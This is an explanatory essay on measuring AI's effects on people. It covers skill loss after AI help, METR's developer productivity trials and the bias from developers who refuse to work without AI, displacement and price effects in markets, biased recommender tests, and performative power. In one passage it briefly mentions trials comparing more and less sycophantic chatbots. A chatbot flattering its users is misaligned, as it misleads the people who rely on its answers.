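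Part of the loss may come from lower effort rather than lower ability. People who had lost the AI skipped more of the final problems in all three experiments, though the difference in the second could easily have arisen by chance. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and people with more at stake might have skipped fewer problems.

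The way people used the AI may also matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use it, so the two groups might have differed to begin with. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. In that logic-puzzle experiment, making AI help cheaper led people to request more of it. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone, but they may have been the ones who found the puzzles hardest.

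Liu and colleagues' experiments can't show a habituation effect, because nobody received AI for the first time on the final problems. They also cover only 10 to 15 minutes of work, followed immediately by the test. A 6-point drop on that test could disappear within an hour or grow over months of daily use.

Evidence from longer use is harder to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI afterwards. If nothing else had changed, the skilling effect would be −6 percentage points. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients differed between the two periods in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors,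 and that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. A comparison group of doctors who never had AI would have shown how much detection changed for other reasons.

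## When people refuse to work without the AI

The more people rely on an AI tool, the harder it is to find people willing to work without it for a trial. Two trials of AI coding tools, begun about six months apart, show how quickly this can become a problem for the comparison group.

### Two trials of AI coding tools

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran both trials. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR paid them $150 an hour.

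Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI. In about one in six of the AI-allowed recordings that the researchers labelled, the developer never prompted a model.

Most developers followed the study design. They failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%. Developers dropped another 24 tasks, mostly because the work proved too hard or no longer mattered, and said the ban on AI was not the reason. In 54 labelled recordings of tasks without AI, the researchers found three cases of cheating.

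METR (2026) started the second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The trial paid developers $50 an hour and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

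A negative figure means that AI saved time. Both intervals from the second trial include zero. In METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the data an "unreliable signal", mainly because more developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

Some developers refused to join METR's trial, and a growing share told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even when they could choose the tasks and METR paid for their time. The lower pay probably contributed to these refusals, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more. If the developers who refuse are those who gain most from AI, the trial underestimates the average benefit.

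This argument assumes that people who expect to gain a lot from AI really do. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its developers expected AI to save them time but took longer with it. A reanalysis of the second trial offers some support for the assumption. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI reduced the time developers spent by 12% on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no margin of error.

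Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A simple example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI saves 50% of the time on half of them and 10% on the rest. The true average saving is 30%. If developers withhold half of the tasks with the large saving, 25 of those and 50 of the others remain out of every 100, and the trial finds

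(25 × 50% + 50 × 10%) / 75 ≈ 23%

If they withhold all the tasks with the large saving, the trial finds 10%.

The coin toss still assigns submitted tasks at random, so 23% is the correct average for them. Weighting can't recover the average for all tasks, because the tasks developers withhold have no chance of appearing in either group, which violates the positivity condition.

METR's survey counted the developers who withheld tasks, not the tasks they withheld, so nobody knows how large the correction should be. Suppose the new developers' true saving on submitted tasks was 4%, and AI would have saved 50% on the withheld ones. The average saving over all tasks would be about 9% if they withheld a tenth of their tasks, and 27% if they withheld half. As a rough illustration, TFD assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing ones resemble those with the largest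 gains in the data, which gives about 20%. A future trial could narrow the range by asking developers to log every task they withhold, along with their two forecasts.

### Unfinished tasks, changed work and parallel agents

Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Because developers abandon these tasks after the coin toss, the comparison is biased even among submitted tasks. Suppose developers forecast four hours for every task without AI, but half take two hours and half take six. AI halves both times, so the average falls from four hours to two, a saving of 50%. If developers abandon half of the six-hour tasks in the group without AI, that group's average drops to 3.3 hours and the apparent saving to 40%. Adjusting for developers' forecasts, as the first trial's analysis did, wouldn't correct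 the bias in this example because every task had the same forecast.

Lost practice would push the estimate the other way, because developers who have become worse at working alone take longer without AI.

AI also changes which tasks people choose. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of the resulting gain, using the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer completes four of each. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer completes four documents and eight code changes.

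- *Old tasks:* the original day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- *New tasks:* the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI and now takes eight, a gain of 50%.
- *Value:* if the day's value is √(documents × code changes), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The three measures spread further apart as AI improves. If a code change took five hours without AI and one hour with it, the gains would be 67% on old tasks, 200% on new tasks and 124% in value. The gain in value always lies between the other two if people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task. METR acknowledges that the order can reverse when they don't, and the developers in the first trial were badly wrong about how much AI helped them.

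In METR's trials, developers listed tasks knowing they had an even chance of getting to use AI. Their lists probably fell somewhere between the mix of tasks they would choose without AI and the mix they would choose with it, so this shift in task choice could make an estimate of the gain in value too high or too low. Some developers also said the finished work itself differed with AI, for instance in code quality or the number of tests, which a comparison of times doesn't capture.

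Coding agents make it hard to record how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something else during the 50 minutes it runs. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, using AI doesn't finish it any sooner, but it cuts the time the developer spends on it by 83%. Developers told METR that they struggled to report their time in such cases. If they spend those 50 minutes on a task without AI, interruptions from the agent may slow that task down. This interference between tasks would make AI look better than it is.

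Trials that measure one task at a time may also miss much of the benefit of running several agents at once. METR (2026) found larger time savings among staff who ran more agents in parallel, but the comparison covered only seven people and doesn't show that running more agents caused the savings.

METR regards the second trial's estimates as a likely lower bound. It considers the missing developers and tasks the most serious problems, and both probably caused the trial to miss large time savings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and describes the new data as evidence that recent models cause "material acceleration". The trial's figures alone are too imprecise to establish this, so the conclusion also rests on the argument about selection and on what developers told METR. In the first trial, developers' impressions were off by about 40 percentage points.

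### Similar problems in other trials

Trials of this kind, often called *human uplift studies*, measure how access to AI changes people's performance. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of their interviews with 16 practitioners, who discussed 16 studies in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and medicine. All but one of the studies were randomised trials, and the median study had 110 participants.

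The comparison groups that practitioners described varied widely. Some had only basic internet search, while others had human experts or other software, so the same "uplift" figure can be measured against different baselines. It is also hard to keep a comparison group from using AI. One interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues consider the usual remedies inadequate for both problems.

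The interviews suggest that trouble with the comparison group is common, but they don't show how many trials it has spoiled or that refusal is widespread. Interviewees said that professionals are expensive to recruit and malicious attackers are impossible to recruit, but none of the recruitment problems they described involved people unwilling to give up AI. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, just as METR's second trial was starting, so refusal may have become more common since.

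### Measuring without a willing comparison group

METR proposes higher pay and shorter trials, which could bring some developers back. But the extra cost of having them work without AI grows with the tool's usefulness. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours by hand costs $3,000, compared with $300 if AI cuts it to two hours.

METR also considers assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, because they could lose AI for all their work. This design would also give less precise estimates from the same number of developers.

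METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task, so developers couldn't choose their own, and nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the baseline was an older model, the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Repeating such comparisons could track progress from model to model, but measuring the total gain would require at least one comparison with a group working without AI.

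When people won't work without AI, researchers can ask them to imagine doing so. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about how much it raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. This gap fits METR's argument that people take on extra tasks that are quick with AI but not worth much. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know how wrong developers' estimates were in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

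The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay. It suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month so that their answers have real consequences. This would also show more clearly what it costs to recruit a comparison group.

Usage records don't rely on memory, but researchers still have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. In its study of staff who ran parallel agents, METR had a language model make these estimates from 5,305 coding transcripts. They implied that AI made the seven people between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the recorded tasks. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, because people use AI where they expect it to help and on work they would otherwise skip. For one person whose work METR checked, about 47% of the estimated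 time was for work that person would otherwise have skipped. The research institute Epoch AI treats a similar estimate as an upper bound because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

Researchers can also compare a company with its own past. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If research output is √(code × other work), and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write more lines to do the same job. If its code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure that Kwa takes from METR's first trial, output rises by a factor of about 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

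Firms that haven't yet adopted AI can also provide a comparison. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended studying phased product launches, in which some people get a tool later than others for practical reasons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses differences in when 718 firms adopted AI coding tools. Nobody has to give up AI for this method, but firms choose when to adopt, so it relies on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends.

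Chen and Stratton found that AI made coding more productive, but firms' software output did not rise to match. When developers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for revisions more often. METR's trials recorded the developer's time but not the reviewer's, so they would have missed this extra work.

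## Effects through shared markets and retrained models

Users of an AI tool compete with everyone else for scarce resources such as reviewers' time. One person's use can affect strangers through this competition, or through a model retrained on everybody's data. In both cases, a trial that randomises individuals can poorly predict the effect of full deployment, sometimes even getting its sign wrong.

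### How a price carries an effect

In a hypothetical market for translations, a freelancer completes 10 documents a week, or 12 with an AI tool. Each $10 fall in the price raises weekly demand by one document per freelancer, and the price settles where demand equals supply.

| Share with the tool | Price per document | Weekly income with the tool | Weekly income without it | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
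| 0% | $110 | $1,320 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| 50% | $100 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 100% | $90 | $1,080 | $900 | $1,080 |

A trial that gave the tool to half the freelancers would find a gain of $200 a week, but giving it to all of them lowers each freelancer's income by $20 a week. Clients gain about $220 a week per freelancer from the lower price. An audit would therefore show a small loss if it counted only freelancers and a large gain if it also counted clients.

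Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, work out the direct and indirect effects for large markets of this kind. The direct effect is the difference the treatment makes at the going price, here $200 at half coverage. With a single price p, the indirect effect is

Indirect effect = −(dy/dp) × [z(1) − z(0)] / (dz/dp)

Here y is the average outcome and z is excess demand (demand minus supply). The term z(1) − z(0) is the change in excess demand when one person gets the treatment at a fixed price. In the example, the tool adds two documents to supply, so this term is −2. A $1 rise in the price lowers demand by 0.1 documents per freelancer and raises average income by $11. The indirect effect is −11 × (−2)/(−0.1) = −$220, and the marginal policy effect is 200 − 220 = −$20.

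An ordinary trial can estimate the direct effect but not the indirect one, because everyone in the market faces the same price. Munro and colleagues propose making small random changes to each person's price, for instance by varying a platform's fees. If clients who pay $1 more order slightly less, the researcher can use the difference to estimate how strongly demand responds to price, and put that estimate into the formula.

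This method assumes that people affect each other only through prices, so it would miss the effect of freelancers teaching each other to use the tool. Like any marginal effect, the result can be a poor guide to the effect of a full roll-out. In the example, the marginal effect is +$20 when no one has the tool yet, because the higher price makes the direct effect larger.

### When a written rule allocates the places

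Some markets allocate scarce places by a fixed rule that a researcher can rerun. In Chile, families rank public schools and an algorithm assigns the places. Each full school has a cutoff, the lowest priority score it admits. One family's choices can affect other families through these cutoffs, much as they would through prices.

*Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2025) uses this structure to estimate the effect of telling families about school quality. In outline, the method weights the lists from informed families to represent all families and runs the assignment algorithm on them. It then does the same with the lists from uninformed families and compares the results. An analysis that ignored competition for places found that information raised low-income families' access to good schools by 1.5 percentage points, but the estimated effect of informing all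 families, with competition included, was 0.7 points. Informing a chosen subset of families would raise access by 1 point, more than informing everyone, because fewer families would crowd into the same schools.

These estimates rely on families' own reports of whether they knew about the information, not on random assignment. The method also assumes that a family's ranking doesn't depend on how many other families are informed, an assumption that fails if parents pass on what they learned. Within those limits, the method could suit an AI system whose output feeds into an admissions algorithm or some advertising auctions. Employers rarely follow a fixed rule, so measuring competition for jobs requires a different kind of experiment.

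### A French experiment on displacement

*Displacement* happens when people who get help finding work take jobs that others would otherwise have got. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, measured it by randomising the share of people offered help in each labour market. In the programme, private placement firms gave intensive counselling to job seekers under 30 with at least a two-year degree, most of whom had been looking for stable work for six months or more.

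The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly chose which market would offer counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would get the offer. In this *saturation design*, the markets at 0% show what happens to job seekers when nobody nearby gets the programme.

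Among people who had no job at the start, those offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than people in the same markets who weren't offered it. But those who weren't offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in markets without the programme. Relative to that last group, the offer therefore raised a person's chance by only about 0.4 points, and more than four-fifths of the apparent benefit came from the comparison group's loss. The gains had disappeared after 12 months, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations.

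The estimate of displacement is imprecise and only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. Crépon and colleagues also could not show that displacement grew with the share of people offered counselling. One reason is that only about 19% of young job seekers in a typical occupation were eligible. Raising the share of eligible people offered counselling from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share among all young job seekers by only 9.5 percentage points, and fewer than half of those offered counselling took it up. The researchers also had no data on ineligible job seekers, who may have lost jobs to the programme's participants too.

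The amount of displacement depends on whether employers create more jobs when applicants search harder. If they do, extra effort by some applicants does not reduce the others' chances of finding work. If the number of jobs is fixed, as in the earlier example of 100 applicants, any job that one applicant gains is lost to another. Crépon and colleagues argue that hiring responds least in a slump, when what firms can sell limits the number of jobs. Their results fit this argument because displacement was concentrated in high-unemployment areas among people who entered the programme as the 2008 recession approached. A trial of an AI job-search tool during a boom could therefore understate how many people the tool would displace in a recession.

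### AI-written applications in a freelance market

The most detailed evidence on generative AI in a job market comes from the cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, where nobody randomised coverage. Cui and colleagues compared workers with and without access in the same market, so their estimate of 0.38 extra callbacks per 100 applications could partly reflect callbacks lost by workers without access. They found no change in the total number of callbacks. If that total was truly fixed, any callbacks gained by workers with access were lost by workers without it, as in the example of 100 applicants.

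The comparison also cancels out changes that reached everyone, such as employers' discounting of tailored letters. Employers began discounting them within a month of the launch, and the effect was stronger among those who had recently hired for similar work. The link between workers' reputation scores and callbacks also strengthened by 22%, which would favour established workers over newcomers whether or not either group used the tool. Van Inwegen and colleagues had predicted that writing assistance would "ruin" writing as a signal. But these changes were measured by comparing outcomes before and after the launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before it, so the tool may not be the only cause.

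Galdin and Silbert simulate a market in which employers can't use letters to identify able workers, so applicants compete more on price. Wages fall by 5% and workers' total gains from the market fall by 4%. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower wages roughly offset the loss from hiring less able workers. Able workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs and can't bid as low.

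Wages fell in the simulation, but Cui and colleagues found no change in bids or wages in the five months after the launch. The two results may still be compatible. Workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, and letters became less informative rather than useless, whereas the simulation removes the signal completely. Wages might also take longer to adjust. A saturation experiment could help settle the question by giving such a tool to different shares of workers in separate markets.

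### When a test picks the wrong algorithm

A video platform's ranking algorithm allocates viewers' limited attention. Platforms often test a new algorithm by using it to score a random half of creators' videos while the old one scores the rest. Videos from the two halves compete for the same attention, so a useless change can look valuable.

Suppose each slot in a feed has two equally good candidate videos, and a new algorithm doubles a video's weight in the draw for the slot. A full launch would double every video's weight, so viewers would see the same mix as before. But in a test that applies the algorithm to a random half of the videos, half of the slots have one video with doubled weight and one without, and the one with doubled weight wins two-thirds of the time. Videos with doubled weight therefore get 58% of all views and 40% more likes in total than the others.

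Comparing likes per view would fix that problem, but the result would still depend on which viewers see each group of videos. Suppose the new algorithm doubles the weight only for keen viewers, who make up half the audience and like 20% of what they see, while other viewers like 4%. Keen viewers then account for 54% of the views of videos with the new score and 45% of the views of the others, so the like rates are 12.6% and 11.3%. The true effect is still zero, and an algorithm that slightly reduced likes could still score better in the test.

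Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, correct for both problems by modelling the competition between videos. For a given viewer, the chance that the platform shows video k is

exp(aₖ + wₖbₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ + wⱼbⱼ)

Here aₖ is the video's score under the old algorithm, bₖ is what the new algorithm adds, and wₖ is 1 if the video gets the new score and 0 if not. The sum runs over all the candidates for the slot. Neural networks estimate a and b from the videos the platform showed, and another network predicts how a viewer responds to each video. The researchers then compare the predicted responses when every w is 1 with those when every w is 0. A final step uses the random assignment to correct for moderate errors in the networks.

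The model assumes that a video's own score doesn't depend on which other videos are in the test, and that viewers respond to the video itself and not to the algorithm that chose it. It also takes the supply of videos and the candidates for each slot as given. These assumptions let the researchers predict what happens when every candidate for a slot gets the new score. With 15 candidates per slot, the test produces this only once in 32,768 slots. A neural network without this structure had to extrapolate to this case and did badly.

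Zhan and colleagues checked their method on Weixin Channels, a large Chinese short-video platform, over eight days in 2024. They divided viewers and creators into three sealed sub-platforms. The first ran the usual test, the second used only the new algorithm, and the third used only the old one. Comparing the second and third gave a benchmark without competition between the algorithms.

| Measure of engagement | Benchmark | Structured model | Simple comparisons |
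|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | No clear effect | No clear effect | Gain |
| Outcome 2 | Loss | Loss | Gain |
| Outcome 3 | Gain | Gain | Gain |

In the usual test, videos with the new score got 56% of views, and their viewers differed from other videos' viewers by 7% to 9% on four traits that predict engagement. For outcome 2, the simple comparisons would have led the platform to adopt an algorithm that made things worse. The evidence covers one algorithm and three outcomes that the platform keeps confidential. Each sub-platform held only a third of the market, so the benchmark may differ from the effect on the whole platform.

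### Models trained on both groups' data

The Weixin method treats the videos and viewers as fixed, but over a longer period an algorithm changes the data used to train its successors. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes experiments in which a small test group gets a new model while the incumbent serves everyone else. Most of the training data then come from people's reactions to the incumbent's recommendations, so the new model has little chance to learn from reactions to its own recommendations.

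The platform wants to know the full-launch effect, which is the average outcome after everything has adapted to the new model minus the average outcome after everything has adapted to the old one. The test compares the two models while everything is adapted mostly to the old one. Zheng and Zhao call the test's estimate minus the full-launch effect *algorithm adaptation bias*. It equals how far the old model falls short of its own full-launch level in the test, minus how far the new model falls short of its own.

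For example, suppose viewers like 10% of a new model's recommendations when none of its training data come from those recommendations, and 12% when all of them do. For the old model, the figures are 9% and 11%. Both rates rise linearly with the share of such data.

| Share of users with the new model | Like rate, new model | Like rate, old model | Measured effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.1% | 10.9% | −0.8 |
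| 50% | 11.0% | 10.0% | +1.0 |
| Full launch compared with no launch | 12.0% | 11.0% | +1.0 |

In the 5% test, the new model is 1.9 points below its full-launch level and the old model is only 0.1 points below its own. This biases the comparison by −1.8 points, so a true gain of 1 point appears as a loss of 0.8 points. The 50% test gives the right answer here only because both models benefit equally from their own data.

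Small tests can also miss effects that don't come from retraining. An unfamiliar video may need a large audience before it catches on, and a multiplayer game needs enough players in the test group. Creators have little reason to adapt their work to an algorithm that reaches few people.

Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, report that a new thumbnail format showed no clear effect in tests before each of two launches, but later analyses found a gain both times. They also report that changes to the ranking algorithm showed small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. They give no effect sizes and don't explain how the later analyses ruled out other changes as the cause, so these cases illustrate the bias but don't measure it.

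Zheng and Zhao expect the bias usually to favour the incumbent, but it can also favour the new model. A new algorithm that never recommends unfamiliar videos can do well in a small test because the incumbent keeps finding good ones that the new algorithm can then recommend. After a full launch, the incumbent would no longer be running to find them.

### Designs that change the comparison

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomising something other than individuals.

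| What the researcher randomises | What it can recover | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals in one market | Direct effect at the trial's coverage | Changes that reach both groups |
| Individuals, plus small price changes | Marginal policy effect | Effects that don't travel through prices |
| Whole clusters | Global treatment effect | Effects that cross between clusters |
| The share treated in each market | Effects on treated and untreated people at each level of coverage | Effects on people outside the study or in other markets |
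| Time periods in one market | Short-run global treatment effect | Slow adaptation |
| Users, with separate training data for each group | Effect of a model that learns from its own users | Competition and creators' adaptation |

*Cluster designs* work only if people affect each other mainly within clusters. Randomising whole cities would not help with the translators if clients hire online from anywhere. With half of the cities treated, the price would be $100 in all of them, and the estimated gain would again be $200. Clustering also reduces precision, because a trial with a million people in 20 cities has only 20 independently assigned units.

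A saturation design also needs separate markets, but it can show how effects change with coverage. If it includes markets at 0% and 100% coverage, it also measures the global effect of treating everyone eligible. The French experiment shows that researchers need to vary the treated share of all competitors, not just of those who qualify for the study.

A *switchback design* turns the treatment on and off for a whole market at random times, which suits platforms that have no natural clusters. In the translation market, it would correctly estimate the loss of $20 if prices adjusted within hours and each period lasted a week. If prices took months to adjust, they would stay near $100, and the estimate would be a gain of about $200. Retraining causes a similar problem. A platform that switches algorithms daily but trains on the past month's data always serves a model trained on data from both.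 Any skilling effect would also carry over into the "off" periods, so they wouldn't show a world without the tool. Longer periods reduce these problems but leave fewer comparisons. Zhan and colleagues rejected switchbacks for their platform because engagement there varied too much over time.

For markets with buyers and sellers, *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2024) treats each buyer–seller pair as a unit. Randomising buyers is a natural choice if one buyer's treatment doesn't affect another buyer's outcomes, and likewise for sellers. If treatment affects others on both sides, a weaker assumption may still hold, that a pair's outcome depends only on its own treatment, the share of sellers treated for that buyer and the share of buyers treated for that seller. This exposure mapping for pairs would miss a market-wide price change.

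With separate training data, each model learns only from the group it serves. In the like-rate example, this would recover the full gain of 1 point, provided each group supplies enough data. Zheng and Zhao recommend groups of equal size, because a model serving 5% of users would otherwise learn from one-nineteenth as much data as the other. But maintaining two training systems is expensive, and both models would still recommend videos from the same creators, who may adapt to a mixture of the two models.

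An easier option is to raise the new model's share of users in stages and see whether its measured advantage grows. Growth would suggest adaptation, though other changes during the roll-out could produce the same pattern. Staggering the stages across several markets would help separate adaptation from those other changes, as long as each market had its own model. A company that trains a single model on data from all its markets can't isolate the effects of retraining this way.

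## Performative power: how far a system could move people

Once all 100 applicants for the 50 jobs use the AI writing tool, each has a 50% chance of a job, the same as before the tool existed. But the tool's operator could still change their chances. If the operator withdrew the tool from half of the applicants, those who kept it would have a 60% chance and the others would have a 40% chance.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of what an operator could change. The name comes from *performative* predictions, which affect what they predict. For example, if a navigation app forecasts a clear road, drivers take that road and fill it. Performative power is the largest average change in people's data or behaviour that the operator could cause by its choice of action:

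P = max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ E[dist(zᵢ, zᵢ(f))]

Here zᵢ is person i's current data, zᵢ(f) is the data they would have if the operator took action f, and F is the set of available actions. dist measures how far apart two data points are, and E averages over any randomness in the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, points out that the same formula can describe the past. If F contains only an action the operator has already taken, P is the size of the change that action caused.

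In the job market, suppose nobody has the tool yet and the operator chooses what share p of applicants will get it. Let zᵢ be a person's chance of a job, and let the distance be the absolute change in that chance. Users then gain 0.25(1 − p)/(1 + 0.5p) and non-users lose 0.25p/(1 + 0.5p), so the average distance is

0.5p(1 − p) / (1 + 0.5p)

| Share given the tool | User's gain (points) | Non-user's loss (points) | Average distance | Average change |
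|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.2 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0 |
| 45% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 0.101 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 14.3 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Although the global treatment effect is zero, the operator's power is about 0.10, which it reaches by giving the tool to 45% of applicants. Gains and losses cancel in the average change, but both add to the average distance, which shows that the operator can redistribute chances.

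### What the analyst has to choose

Hardt and colleagues don't specify which people, which actions or which measure of distance to use. On a video platform, the people could be viewers, described by the time they spend on one genre, or creators, described by the features of their videos. Averaging over a wide population can hide a concentrated effect. If an operator could change the job chances of 2% of people by 50 percentage points and nobody else's, its power over the whole population would be only 0.01.

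Adding actions to the set can raise P but never lower it. Suppose half of the applicants already have the tool. If the operator can only extend it to everyone or withdraw it from everyone, each person's chance changes by 10 points and the operator's power is 0.10. If it can also swap access between the two halves, everyone's chance changes by 20 points and its power is 0.20. In a model where people adapt to a firm's decision rule, Hardt and colleagues similarly find that a firm has the most power when it can tailor the rule to each person. They also find that two firms offering identical services have no power in equilibrium, but this result counts only actions that don't lose the firm money. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) considers a different kind of action, in which an institution steers people by obscuring or misdescribing its decision system.

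An operator's options also differ from the alternatives people would have without the system. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) makes this point about trials that compare more and less sycophantic chatbots. Such a trial shows the effect of changing the design, but the effect of adopting the chatbot depends on what it replaces, such as a talk with a friend.

The distance determines which changes count and how much. If it is the absolute change in viewing time, an extra hour of lectures counts as much as an extra hour of gambling streams. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat power as a potential for harm, and say that showing actual harm needs further argument. The distance should also compare people's chances rather than their results. If a lottery decided among equal applicants, repeating it would change the result for about half of them, even if the operator did nothing.

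Finally, the analyst has to choose how long after the action to measure its effect. Users might click whatever comes first this week but learn to look further down the page by next month. Creators might need a year to change the kind of videos they make.

### Learning and steering

A firm that predicts people's behaviour can do better by *learning* (fitting its model to existing data) or by *steering* (choosing a model partly for how people will respond to it).

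Suppose a platform promotes videos with a quality score of at least 50, the point at which a video is as likely to be good as bad. Creators value promotion enough to do the work of raising their score by up to 10 points, though this work doesn't improve the video. With the threshold at 50, videos that started at 40 or above get promoted. If the platform anticipates this and sets the threshold at 60, it promotes only those that started at 50 or above, so its decisions are more accurate. But creators who started between 50 and 60 now have to do useless work to be promoted, and for those who started at 50, that work cancels out the whole benefit of promotion.

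A firm with little power gains little from steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that

loss from learning ≤ lowest possible loss + 4LP

Both losses are prediction errors after people have responded to the model, and L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance in the data. No model moves people more than P from their current data on average, so the data under any two models are at most 2P apart, and a given model's loss on them differs by at most 2LP. The proof uses this limit on the loss difference twice, to compare the old training data with the data the learned model would produce and with the data the best possible model would produce.

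For example, suppose a platform predicts how many minutes each viewer will watch, and its loss is the average error in minutes, so L is 1. If no model could change viewing by more than half a minute on average, and none could change anything else about viewers, steering could reduce the error by at most two minutes more than learning. With a power of 10 minutes, the limit would be 40 minutes, which might be too high to rule anything out. High power doesn't show that steering would benefit the operator, who may have no use for the changes the platform can cause.

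### A lower bound from the order of items

An analyst can't test every action, but doesn't need to. Because P is a maximum, the effect of any one available action is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues apply this to the order in which a platform displays items:

1. Suppose the platform gives each item a score and shows the two highest-scoring items in order. If it can adjust the scores by at least the gap between those two, it can swap them for every user.
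2. The distance adds up the changes in each user's chance of choosing each item. It is therefore at least as large as the change for the item that was on top.
3. If users don't affect one another, the effect of swapping items for one user at a time is also the effect of swapping them for everyone. Power is then at least as large as the average effect of position.

Researchers can reuse existing estimates to find a lower bound on performative power. Narayanan and Kalyanam studied search advertisements by comparing ads whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff for the top slot. Moving from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about five clicks for every 1,000 times an ad appeared. Performative power is therefore at least 0.0048. This is 21% of the second slot's rate of 0.0233, and the absolute number is small because few people click on ads at all.

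### An experiment on online search

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how a search result's position affects clicks on Google and Bing, without the companies' cooperation. The study used a Chrome extension that hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds while rearranging it at random. Some searches kept the original order for comparison. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited.

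The 85 participants made 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers excluded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might have been conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

| Swap | Result moved down | Change in its click rate (points) | Share of its clicks lost |
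|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first and second | First | −19 (from 43% to 24%) | 44% |
| Google, first and third | First | −27 | 63% |
| Google, second and third | Second | −6 | 39% |
| Bing, first and second | First | −26 | 53% |

If the theorem's assumptions hold, Google's power over clicks on the top result is at least 0.27. The Bing estimate is much less certain because it comes from only about 600 searches.

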